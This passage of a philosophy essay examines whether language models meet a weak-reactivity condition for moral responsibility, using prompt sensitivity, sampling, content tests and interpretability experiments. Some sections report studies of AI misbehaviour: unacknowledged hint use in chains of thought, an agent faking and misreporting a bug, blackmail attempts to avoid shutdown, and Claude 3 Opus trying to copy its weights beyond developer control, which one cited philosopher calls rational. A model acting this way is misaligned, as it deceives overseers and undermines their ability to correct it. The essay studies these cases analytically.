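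The argument fails because premise 1 states only the loose reading of Fischer and Ravizza's condition. On that reading the argument is valid, and its premises are probably true of a sufficiently unstable model. But the full condition also requires the model to recognise the reason and to reject the application for that reason. If premise 1 includes these requirements, the conclusion no longer follows, because premises 2 and 3 establish only that a reason and a rejection occur together. To repair the argument, the critic would have to show that the model rejects the application because it recognises the forgery. That may be true of some models, but frequent changes in their answers are no evidence for it.

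The two readings are easy to confuse. *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* omits "because of that reason" from its rough general analysis but includes it in its example, in which Emma is playing a video game and would stop because of a friend's call asking her to drive him to the hospital.

### A program that decides by hash

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed size. Changing a single letter of the text usually gives a completely different number. The bank could replace its loan model with a short program that computes a hash of the prompt, then approves the application if the number is even and rejects it if the number is odd.

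The original prompt gives an even number, so the program approves. The table gives invented but typical results for eight additions to that prompt.

| Addition to the prompt | New reason to reject? | Hash | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The payslips are forged." | Yes | Odd | Reject |
| "The applicant forged the payslips." | Yes | Even | Approve |
| "The applicant is using a stolen identity." | Yes | Odd | Reject |
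| "The applicant has never repaid a loan." | Yes | Even | Approve |
| "The payslips are genuine." | No | Odd | Reject |
| "It rained on Tuesday." | No | Odd | Reject |
| An extra space | No | Even | Approve |
| A second full stop | No | Even | Approve |

The program rejects the application in half the cases with a new reason to reject it and in half the cases without one. Both shares would stay close to half over thousands of additions, so knowing that a prompt contains a good reason to reject would not help anyone predict the decision. The program is also about as sensitive as one with two options can be. If we compare every prompt with every other, the decisions can differ in at most about half the pairs, because two edits that each reverse the decision together restore the original one.

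On the loose reading, the first row is enough for the program to pass. If that row had come out even, another reason would almost certainly have changed the decision. The chance that none of *n* added reasons changes it is (1/2)ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand for ten reasons and one in a million for twenty.

On the full reading, the program fails the condition however many prompts we try. It computes its number from the characters, exactly as it would from a page of random letters, and nothing in it distinguishes a forged payslip from rain. It never recognises a reason, so it can't act for one. Cyr and Tognazzini's *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility* makes this failure plainer by building regular receptivity into its statement of weak reactivity. On that version, the agent must do otherwise "for the reason in question" in one of the scenarios that make up an understandable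 pattern of recognition, and the hash program has no such pattern.

A defender of the argument could reply that the program did reject the first application because of the sentence about forged payslips, since the hash would have been even without it. This is correct as a claim about causes, but the sentence had its effect through its spelling. The application in the second row contains the same report of forgery in other words, and the program approves it.

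The distinction between acting in accordance with a reason and responding to it is standard, and *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons* (Safaei 2024) traces it to Aristotle. Roughly, a person responds to a reason only if the fact that it is a reason explains what they do. The ticket buyer who left the queue because of a phone call acted in accordance with a good reason, the price, but did not respond to it.

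Safaei is discussing rationality, and sets a standard that may be higher than Fischer and Ravizza need. In one of Safaei's examples, Jean drives a friend to work to spare her the embarrassment of arriving late. This good reason moves Jean, but she might have driven her friend even if there had been weightier reasons not to. Safaei therefore denies that Jean is responding to the fact that the reason is decisive. One could reasonably say that Jean still acts for a reason in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. The hash program is less responsive than Jean, because no consideration moves it at all.

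In another respect, Safaei's standard is undemanding. It doesn't require the agent to believe that it has a reason, since most children can respond to reasons without having the concept of one. The agent must instead know how to use the consideration as a reason. The full reading therefore need not exclude a machine just because it has no beliefs about reasons.

Instability also makes a real reaction harder to detect. Suppose a model that acts on forged payslips would reject 95% of the applications that mention them. If a second model ignores them and would reject 1%, the first model is 95 times as likely as the second to reject a given application. If the second model instead decides like the hash program and rejects 50%, the first is only 1.9 times as likely to reject it. Prompt sensitivity therefore makes it harder to show that a model meets the condition, rather than guaranteeing that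 it does, as the critic expected.

### Sampling from an unchanged prompt

A bolder version of the argument leaves the prompt alone and relies on the random choice of each next piece of text, or token. At every step, the model gives each token *i* in its vocabulary a score, zᵢ. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. *T* is the temperature, and higher values make the choice more random. Since the exponential of any finite number is positive, every token has a positive probability at any temperature above zero. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats this as a drawback of softmax, because it leaves a small risk of sampling nonsense.

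Suppose the loan model's answer must begin with either "Approve", which has a score of 10, or "Reject", which has a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the model starts with "Reject" about once in 22,000 attempts. At a temperature of 2 it does so about once in 150, and at 0.5 about once in 485 million. The probability never reaches zero unless the computer rounds it down.

The argument also applies to acts that take more than one token, as most do. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A product of positive numbers is positive, so every text within the length limit is possible, including the command that rejects the loan. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), sampling one token at a time reproduces the probabilities of whole texts exactly. Sampling also rarely picks the most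 likely token at every step. If that token has a probability of 0.45 at each of ten steps, sampling picks it all ten times about once in 2,900 attempts. Many departures from the most likely tokens change only the wording, but some possible ones change the act.

So whatever the model did, it could have done anything else it can express in text, given the same prompt. This version of the argument doesn't need prompt sensitivity, because a model that ignored its prompt and sampled from fixed scores would have the same range of possible acts.

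The result depends on the settings, though. At a temperature of zero, the formula would require dividing by zero, so programs take the token with the highest score instead. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) contrasts this greedy method with sampling, which may select another token. Under the greedy method, the same prompt should always lead to the same decision, so the critic must again change the prompt to get a different one.

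Truncated sampling discards the less likely tokens, then draws at random from the rest. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) describes two common methods. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. In the loan example at a temperature of 1, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 95% keeps only "Approve", so the model can't begin with "Reject". Top-*k* sampling with *k* = 2 keeps both. Sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* also covers, can give low-scoring tokens a probability of exactly zero.

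None of these settings affects the scores the model computes from a given text. It would be very odd if a bank could make its model responsive to reasons by raising the temperature from 0 to 0.1.

In most cases the sampling version fails even on the loose reading. Rerunning an unchanged prompt adds no new reason, so if there was no sufficient reason to reject the application before, there is none now. The exception is a prompt that already contained a sufficient reason. Suppose the model approved an application that openly mentioned forged payslips. Like Fischer's book thief, who already has sufficient reason not to steal, the model already had sufficient reason to reject the application. If the bank ran the same prompt often enough, the model would eventually reject it, and the loose reading would count this as reactivity. These cases matter most for responsibility, because the model did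 something it had good reason not to do.

On the full reading, a rejection that happens by chance is not enough. If the model rejects one application in 22,000 whether or not the payslips are forged, the forgery has nothing to do with the rejection. This is the mere possibility that Fischer contrasts with ability. He notes that some libertarian theories of free will, which hold that free choices must be undetermined, face the same difficulty, because they need to explain how an agent controls something that happens by chance.

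Keshet (2026) makes this point about language models in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, writing that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". Keshet also makes the much stronger claim that these models don't respond to reasons at all, because statistical correlations govern what they do. The randomness of sampling doesn't support that claim. The random draw comes after the model has computed its scores, and those scores might depend on the reasons in the prompt. As *The Token Not Taken* mentions, the softmax formula also gives the probabilities of different choices in discrete choice theory, and a commuter whose choice of transport fits the formula may still care about the fare.

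Randomness needn't destroy control either. Fischer describes an argument by Randolph Clarke that begins with an agent in a deterministic world whose reasons lead to action in the right way. Clarke then replaces the deterministic causes with causes that leave something to chance, and contends that the agent's control remains. Fischer hopes to show that responsibility is compatible with both determinism and indeterminism. If he is right, the loan model's random draws don't settle whether it has control, and we should ask whether forged payslips change its scores, and why.

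### What "empty" could mean

A critic who calls a condition empty might mean that it is true of everything, that it is true of every member of some class, or that it is true but uninformative.

Unlike self-identity, weak reactivity is not true of everything, whichever reading is used. A program that approves every application, whatever the prompt, fails the condition even on the loose reading. Among people, Fischer and Ravizza exclude anyone who acts on a genuinely irresistible urge or whose brain another person is directly manipulating to produce the behaviour.

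A condition can be true of every member of a class and still be useful. Every healthy mammal has lungs, so having lungs doesn't distinguish a dog from a whale, but it distinguishes both from a trout. On the loose reading, the triviality argument comes close to showing that every highly prompt-sensitive system is weakly reactive. The condition then wouldn't distinguish between those systems, but it would still separate them from the program that always approves. On the full reading, the hash program is a counterexample, since it is extremely prompt-sensitive but not reactive at all. The critic could exclude it by considering only language models, and perhaps every current language model meets the condition, but then something other than prompt sensitivity must explain why.

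The complaint that the condition is uninformative is strongest against the loose reading. If we already know that a model's decisions are unstable, we learn almost nothing new when it passes on that reading, and nothing about control. If it passes on the full reading, we learn that its way of deciding can turn at least one recognised reason into action. That isn't much, but it distinguishes the model from the hash program.

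None of this would make weak reactivity wrong as a necessary condition for responsibility. Such a condition is wrong only if someone can be responsible without meeting it, however many people meet it. Nearly everyone who applies for a driving licence can see well enough to drive, but the eyesight requirement is still correct.

Fischer and Ravizza defend their low standard for people in much this way. Alfred Mele describes Fred, an agoraphobic who hasn't left his house for ten years but would leave if it were on fire, and doubts that Fred is responsible for staying in. Fischer and Ravizza reply that Fred's fear is strong but not irresistible, which makes him importantly different from someone who has no control at all. They draw the line between responsible and non-responsible agents at this difference, and leave it to a theory of blame to explain why nobody should reproach Fred.

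A low standard is a bigger problem when the conditions are meant to be jointly sufficient. If an agent meets all of them and still isn't responsible, at least one must be too weak. It is natural to suspect the one that is easiest to meet, though another may be too weak instead. Todd and Tognazzini construct a counterexample to the theory. They call reactivity the "even easier" part to supply, since a single scenario is enough, but they blame the theory's account of receptivity.

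### One success among endlessly many prompts

On the full reading, the triviality argument fails, but the condition still isn't hard to meet. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far more readable ones than anyone could test, and a single success among them is enough to meet the condition.

A loan model could recognise forged payslips, stolen identities and unpaid debts as sufficient reasons to reject an application, and still approve it. It might reject an application only when the prompt says that the applicant will use the money to blow up the bank, because it recognises that reason too and acts on it. Its approvals would then come from a weakly reactive mechanism. Requiring an understandable pattern of recognition wouldn't rule this mechanism out, because the model recognises all the right reasons.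 The model could also make the same decisions under every rewording of the prompt, so the condition's low standard is a separate problem from prompt sensitivity.

Fischer and Ravizza would answer that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to them all. Without that claim, they would need to say how much reactivity is enough. McKenna reports Mele's remark that it is hard to specify how much weaker reactivity may be than receptivity, and adds that a theory offering necessary and sufficient conditions must specify this.

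## When a model changes its answer for a reason

A language model that rejects a loan application because a sentence about forged payslips was added is a harder case than the hash program. The model may have recognised the forgery as a sufficient reason to reject the application, or it may have responded to something else about the added sentence. To tell these possibilities apart, we need an account of acting for a reason.

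### Causes of the right kind

The ticket buyer who can't stand the soloist goes home, but not because of the price. In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that this "because" is causal. Roughly, people act for a reason when their beliefs and desires support an action and cause them to do it. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) describes a causal view as the standard theory of action. On this view, an event is an intentional action if it has "the right kind of causal connection" to certain mental states, usually beliefs, desires and intentions.

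The connection has to be of the right kind because a reason can cause what it supports by the wrong route. In Davidson's example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. His belief and desire caused the outcome they gave him a reason to bring about, but he didn't drop the man for that reason, because he didn't choose to drop him at all. Philosophers call this deviant causation. They have no agreed rule for telling deviant routes from normal ones, and Semler leaves the matter open.

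Deviant routes are easy to imagine in a language model. Suppose someone adds "The payslips are forged" to a very long application. The prompt now exceeds the length limit, so the software cuts off the end, which states the applicant's income, and the model rejects the application because the income is missing. Or suppose training has made the model reject any application containing the word "forged", including one from an applicant who sells hand-forged knives. In both cases the added sentence causes the rejection, but not because it says that somebody cheated.

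These cases suggest two tests. A system passes the content test if the content of the reason makes the difference, rather than its length, position or spelling. It passes the representation test if the content makes the difference because the system represents it and uses that representation in reaching its decision. The model with the shortened prompt fails the content test, since any sentence of the same length would have had the same effect. The model with the habit about "forged" also fails it, though only a careful experimenter would notice.

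The climber passes both tests because he understood the thought that unnerved him, so the tests don't define acting for a reason. But they do suggest a further check. When people act for reasons, an opposing reason pushes them the other way, whereas a terrifying reason to hold on, such as the thought that the man on the rope is his brother, might have loosened the climber's grip just as well.

### Subtracting the effect of an irrelevant edit

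Suppose the bank runs the content test on two models, using the same loan request. It records how often each model refuses the original request, the request with a sufficient reason to refuse added, and the request with an irrelevant sentence of equal length added. These numbers are invented:

| | Original | Reason added | Irrelevant sentence added | Effect of the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 95% | 42% | 53 points |
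| Model B | 40% | 62% | 61% | 1 point |

If the bank had tried only the added reason, both models would have looked responsive, since refusals rise by 55 points for Model A and 22 for Model B. But the irrelevant sentence raises Model B's refusals by 21 points, so almost all of its apparent response comes from the mere fact that the prompt has changed. To remove this effect, the bank subtracts one rise from the other:

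effect of the content = (R − O) − (I − O) = R − I

Here O, R and I are the refusal rates for the original request, the added reason and the irrelevant sentence. The result is 55 − 2 = 53 for Model A and 22 − 21 = 1 for Model B. The original rate cancels out, so the bank doesn't need it to calculate the result, but without it the bank wouldn't know how much either addition changes Model B's refusal rate.

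Chance also affects these figures. With 100 runs of each version, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points for Model A's result and 13 for Model B's. Even with 10,000 runs of each, Model B's one-point difference would be within the margin of error.

Of every 100 requests with the added reason, Model A refuses 95. It would have refused at most 42 of those 95 if the added sentence had been irrelevant. So at least 53 of the refusals depended on which sentence was added, though the bank can't tell which ones.

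Model B may still be weakly reactive despite this result, because the condition needs only one scenario. The model might ignore this reason and act on another, or act on the same reason if it came first in the prompt. Opposite effects may also have cancelled out in the average. But after the subtraction, the 22-point rise is no longer evidence of weak reactivity.

The main doubt about Model A concerns the comparison, because a single irrelevant sentence is a poor control. It may differ from the reason in many ways besides relevance. The bank should add sentences that resemble the reason but don't count against the loan, such as "The payslips are not forged" or "The applicant sells hand-forged knives". It should also describe the forgery without using the word, as in "The employer has never heard of the applicant, who made the documents at home." Finally, it should run the test that the climber's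 nerves would fail, by adding a reason on the other side, such as an auditor's report that clears the applicant, and checking that refusals fall.

A model that does well on all of these almost certainly represents forgery in some way, because otherwise it would need a separate rule for every way of describing forgery. But the content test can't show how that representation leads to the decision, or whether some other consideration influenced the decision more.

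### Hints that models don't mention

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The obvious way to learn why such a model refused a loan is to read its chain of thought. Researchers have tested how far we can trust this text by planting hints in prompts.

*CRoS* (2026), which presents a method for training models to reason more faithfully, describes a careful version of the check. The researchers choose questions that the model answers correctly on its own, then add a hint that points to a wrong answer. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. If it switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch. Another model then reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the hint's influence. The score is the share of switches judged to include this acknowledgment.

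In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a large multiple-choice version with 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of each model's changed answers. Young took the six kinds of hint from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues also found that when further training made models rely on hints more, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

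These percentages depend a good deal on how the cases are classified. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 points. For hints that invited the model to defer to someone else's opinion, some of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. The percentages also depend on which text is examined. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed.

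Still, models clearly do change their answers because of things they don't report. This doesn't show that they weren't acting for reasons, or that the chain of thought is a story made up to fit an answer that came from elsewhere. Some hints are reasons, since a professor's belief that the answer is C is evidence for C. A student who hears this, switches to C and hands in a derivation that doesn't mention the professor has been less than candid, but has still responded to a reason. Acting for a reason and reporting it are different abilities, and weak reactivity requires only the first. People often act for reasons they don't report. Semler mentions that drivers are not aware of every press of the brake. A driver who brakes for a cyclist still does so for a good reason, whether or not they could mention it afterwards.

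An unmentioned hint can also influence the answer through the written reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) shows this by dividing a hint's effect in two. Let P(h, c) be the probability of the hinted answer, where h is 1 if the prompt contains the hint and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the chain of thought, either the one written with the hint (c₁) or the one written without it (c₀). Then, on the usual definitions:

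direct effect = P(1, c₀) − P(0, c₀)

indirect effect = P(0, c₁) − P(0, c₀)

The indirect effect is the part of the hint's effect that remains when we remove the hint from the prompt but keep the reasoning it led to. If the chain of thought only justified the answer after the fact, the indirect effect would be zero. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports a clear indirect effect even for chains that never mention the hint. Some of these chains worked by making the other answers less likely, as when someone who already favours one candidate finds fault with the others.

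That comparison also shows why an indirect effect isn't enough. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a hint might lead a model into an illogical step that it would reject at once without the hint, or might slightly bias each sentence until the biases together decide the answer. To tell these apart, the paper restarts the reasoning many times from different sentences and tracks where the final answers begin to shift. A bad argument that happens to favour the professor's answer is at best a doubtful case of responding to the professor's opinion as evidence.

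It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and trust a stated reason too much. A loan model might write that it is rejecting an application because of forged payslips when it would have rejected it anyway. Young describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or put mistakes into it. How much the answers changed varied a lot between tasks. So a model's stated reason is some evidence of why it acted, but we need a way to check it.

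### Changing what a model represents

A more direct method is to alter a representation inside the model and see whether the decision changes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and after each layer it has a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. For each token in the vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues worked out which change to this vector would make the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce that token at that point or later. The resulting pattern for a word is strong when the model is in a position to say that word, even if it never does. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", the pattern for "spider" is strong in the middle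 layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

They then swapped "spider" for "ant", using this formula:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The original vector is h and the altered vector is h′. V contains the two patterns, c is the amount of each in h, and σ swaps the two amounts. If h contained 5 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" (invented figures), h′ would contain 0.5 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", with everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "6".

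Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals worked in noticeably earlier layers than swapping the numbers directly, so the model seems to have used the animal to arrive at the number. If the "spider" pattern simply contained a bit of "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

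These are questions of fact, but one of the researchers' examples involves a choice. They gave Claude a history of choices between A and B, ending with A. They told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad, and to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. Claude chose A again after a happy outcome and B after a sad one. Both prompts mentioned both strategies, but patterns for words like "repeat" were strong after the happy outcome, and patterns for words like "switch" were strong after the sad one. When the researchers swapped these patterns, the choice reversed in both cases.

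This comes quite close to what weak reactivity requires. A bad outcome is a reason to switch, the model represents switching as the thing to do, and that representation changes what it does. But the patterns represent the strategy, not the reason for it. A critic could accept that the represented strategy caused the choice and still doubt that the bad outcome led to the strategy in the right way. To address this doubt for the loan model, one would have to find its representation of the forgery itself, replace it with a representation of genuine payslips, and see whether the model then approved the loan.

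In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write short ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work to ask for them. They then tested it, without interruptions, on 27 records of a software agent that had failed to find a bug and had faked one. The model had to write a progress report, which another model scored from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting it as real. The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the patterns for 176 words to do with ethics and reflection, such as "honestly" and "truth", the score rose to 0.22. The same removal made no difference to the untrained model, so the improvement in honesty depended largely on these patterns. On a second set of tasks, in which the system prompt contained a hidden instruction to deceive the user, removing the patterns reversed only part of the improvement.

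The method can also show that a model did the right thing for some other reason. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 is an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down that day. In 180 runs it never attempted blackmail. The researchers then removed patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which were strong while the model read the emails. After this change, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In at least some cases, then, it had held back partly because it recognised that the situation wasn't real, and would not have done so just because blackmail is wrong. This is similar to the case of the ticket buyer who left because of the soloist. In the great majority of the altered runs, though, the model still refused and appealed to ethical principles in its reasoning.

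A swap that has no effect is harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its pattern for "Spanish" with its pattern for "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The passage's language affected the continuation without relying on the swapped patterns. A loan model might likewise process forged payslips in a practised way that these patterns don't capture, so failing this version of the representation test wouldn't prove that the model had no representation of the forgery.

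The patterns also correspond to single tokens, whereas a reason is normally a whole claim. Strong patterns for "forged", "payslips" and "applicant" would not show whether the applicant committed the forgery or was its victim. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, thinks that problems like this make it infeasible to identify beliefs and desires inside AI systems for the foreseeable future. Programs that try to tell from a model's internal states whether it believes a sentence can fail when someone adds a "not". Even if we found a representation of the claim that the payslips are forged, we would still have to establish whether the system believes this, wants it or dreads it.

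Fleig-Goldstein wrote this in January 2026, before Gurnee and colleagues published their results, and the swaps answer part of the objection. Gurnee and colleagues changed a representation and observed what happened to the choice, rather than inferring a belief from a correlation. This is the sort of evidence that a causal account of acting for a reason requires. The swaps don't solve the problem of whole claims, for which the bank would do better to rely on the content test, with its negated and reworded sentences.

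### Representing a reason and recognising it

Even if a model passed both tests for forged payslips, Keshet would deny that it acts for reasons, because he thinks nothing in the model means anything to the model itself. A thermometer's display of 22°C seems to be about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the display is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet calls this derived intentionality and thinks that language models have no other kind. Training teaches them which words tend to follow which, so a model that writes several explanations and picks the most frequent one hasn't understood them as competing reasons. It may say that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking them, and Keshet thinks it can't reconcile the two.

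Sekatskaya has a good reply to the point about training. The goal of training is to predict the next word, but that goal doesn't determine what kind of mechanism training produces. If the best way to predict text is to build an internal model of what the text is about, training may well produce one. The spider experiment supports this, since it isn't obvious why a mechanism that tracked only which words follow which would represent a spider that is never mentioned. Sekatskaya is also a functionalist, so she takes mental states to be whatever plays the right causal role, in a brain or a computer. On this view, a model recognises a forgery if it has an internal state that plays the causal role of recognising one.

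Keshet considers functionalism but rejects this last step. He thinks even a complex functional organisation doesn't make a system's states meaningful to the system. Swapping patterns couldn't refute him, because he could always say that the patterns mean "spider" only to the researchers who labelled them. But much of what he asks for goes beyond weak reactivity. Seeing one's actions as one's own falls under the separate requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own, and contradictory views about promises bear on receptivity. A model could fail both requirements, and so not be responsible for anything, but still react to one reason in one scenario.

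Even philosophers who are more open to artificial agents disagree about what recognition requires. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung discusses Patrick Butlin's proposal that some game-playing and similar systems already act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, and act on those facts. Dung thinks this standard is too easy to meet. He suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and then endorse or revise them. Claude's choice between A and B probably meets Butlin's standard but not Dung's, or at least the experiment doesn't show that it meets Dung's. But Dung offers his conditions as sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary, and Safaei's point about children suggests that they aren't.

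Others think the missing ingredient is consciousness. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom Semler quotes, holds that an agent must "feel the pull" of moral reasons and not merely process them. Semler replies that to respond to moral reasons, an agent must notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against an action, and be able to change its decision accordingly. In one example, Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would hurt nobody. He has to notice the possible injury, count it against the short route, and be able to take the other. Semler argues that none of this requires feeling anything. If we learned that someone had made a long series of sensible moral decisions without being influenced by feelings, we wouldn't conclude that they had been unresponsive to moral reasons.

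Semler is discussing phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning and guiding action, and Semler considers it plainly necessary for moral agency. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this kind of availability and take no position on whether Claude feels anything. If Semler is right, their results could count as evidence of responsiveness to reasons even if Claude feels nothing.

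A defender of Véliz could object that Semler defines responsiveness by what it does, which leaves feelings out from the start. Semler partly anticipates this and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary. The argument is also about what is possible. Semler doesn't claim that any existing AI system is a moral agent, explicitly excludes simple chatbots, and expects the relevant abilities to be hard to build.

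Sekatskaya argues that existing systems respond to reasons to some degree. She points to the way they balance helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, their ability to set intermediate goals, and the experiments on Claude's internal patterns. She says the experiments "decisively establish" that processes analogous to human deliberation determine what the models write. That is too strong, because many of the swaps failed and some tasks didn't depend on the patterns at all. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see close similarities to the human brain's system for sharing information, but they also discuss the limits of the parallel and propose further tests. Sekatskaya's more modest claim, that current models show some responsiveness, is much better supported. If recognising a reason requires only a representation that plays the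 right role in producing a choice, some Claude models probably satisfy the full reading for at least some of their choices.

Sekatskaya also cites a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues that looks like a content test. They gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to copy its weights to somewhere outside its developer's control. The model tried to copy them in 35% to 80% of runs when it had information about a new training objective that conflicted with its values, compared with 0.5% without that information. The difference is large, but Sekatskaya mentions no comparison with an irrelevant passage of the same length. In the worst cases that Libert and colleagues found, rewording alone shifted a model's decisions by even more.

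Even a perfect control would not settle whether the model had a sufficient reason to try to copy itself out of its developer's reach. Sekatskaya regards the attempt as rational from the model's own point of view, since retraining would change what it values. Weak reactivity does not require a moral reason, but it does require a sufficient one, and it is far from clear that an AI system's wish to keep its present values justifies such an attempt.

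## What must stay the same when the prompt changes

When a new prompt changes a model's decision, the change is evidence about the original decision only if the same mechanism produced both. The triviality argument relies on treating the weights as the mechanism, since they stay the same across prompts. But other things in a language model could also count as its mechanism, and whether the model is weakly reactive can depend on which one we choose.

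### Telling human mechanisms apart

Fischer and Ravizza have no general rule for telling one mechanism from another, even in people. When the philosopher Michael Bratman asked how they do it, they admitted that they had no well worked-out theory. They rely on distinctions that seem natural, try to draw them consistently, and ask readers to judge the theory by how well it handles hard cases. For example, they find it clear enough that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning in which someone has implanted crucial inputs by direct manipulation.

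That handles the device in Brown's brain, but not every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* discusses a man addicted to an imaginary drug, Plezu, who would turn it down only if a strong reason gave him considerably more energy or focus. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that a different mechanism would then be at work. McKenna sees no basis for this, because one could equally describe a single mechanism that reacts only to strong reasons. Fischer and Ravizza can't accept that description, since they hold that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any. They seem to count two mechanisms here because their theory needs two.

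As Cyr and Tognazzini state the definition, the other scenario must contain the same *kind* of mechanism, but much else about the agent and the surroundings can differ. In their example, Zoe's older self travels back in time to murder her. Zoe saves herself, and there is no possible scenario in which she lets her older self succeed, because the older self would then never have existed. But the same kind of mechanism could lead Zoe to accept death in other circumstances, such as a war in which she sacrifices herself for her community. To apply this to a language model, we need to know which parts of a prompt are circumstances and which, if any, belong to the mechanism.

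In *Working with Fischer and Ravizza's Account of Moral Responsibility* (2006), Carl Ginet proposes avoiding the problem by not talking about mechanisms. He revises the theory to suit people who, like him, think that we are responsible only for what we could have avoided. He asks whether the agent "as he actually was" at the time would have recognised and acted on a suitable pattern of reasons to do otherwise. In Frankfurt's examples, the device would change the agent if it switched on, so Ginet keeps the dispositions that the agent had while the device was idle and asks how someone with them would have responded.

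Fischer liked the suggestion but worried that the same difficulty would return. We would still need a rule for which differences matter when deciding whether someone in another scenario is the same agent in Ginet's sense. A man who has just heard that his mother is ill differs in many ways from the same man an hour earlier. If all those differences matter, he can't receive a new reason and remain the same agent, but if none of them do, the device doesn't matter either. With a language model, we would have to decide whether "the model as it actually was" includes its instructions.

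Carolina Sartorio also tries to do without mechanisms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. She argues that the actual causes of an action include the absence of reasons against it. If Frank Zappa is playing the banjo and would stop if Jimi Hendrix asked him to play the guitar, the absence of that request is one of the causes of his playing. This may work well for Zappa, but an unstable model's prompt lacks countless sentences that would have changed its output, many of them irrelevant. Sartorio's approach would need a way to separate the absences that matter from the rest.

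### A refused refund

Suppose a travel company uses a language model to answer its customers. The system prompt sets out the refund policy and adds, "Never make exceptions." A woman writes that her husband has died and asks for a refund on a holiday they had booked together. The deadline for cancelling was last week, and the model refuses. An engineer then deletes the sentence about exceptions and sends the woman's message again. This time the model issues the refund.

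Deleting the sentence is a relevant change, because an employer's order normally gives an employee a reason to obey. The deletion therefore removes a reason to refuse, and the bereavement may then be sufficient reason to pay. Suppose the engineer has also run the content test. Without the sentence, the model still refuses customers who have merely changed their plans, but it pays bereaved customers however they phrase the request. We can also grant that it recognises bereavement as a reason. Three of the four clauses of weak reactivity are then satisfied, and whether this case shows weak reactivity depends on whether the mechanism is the same.

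| Candidate for the mechanism | Changes that keep it | Changes that replace it | Same mechanism after the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | Any change of text | Further training or a different model | Yes |
| The weights with the system prompt | Changes to the customer's message | Any edit to the system prompt | No |
| The weights in a given persona | Edits that leave the persona as it was | Edits that shift the persona | Only if the persona survives |
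| The computation on this occasion | Edits that lead to the same kind of processing | Edits that lead to another kind | Depends on how finely we sort computations |
| The whole agent, with tools and memory | New messages and new data from tools | Changes to its tools, memory or standing instructions | Probably not |

### The weights and the system prompt

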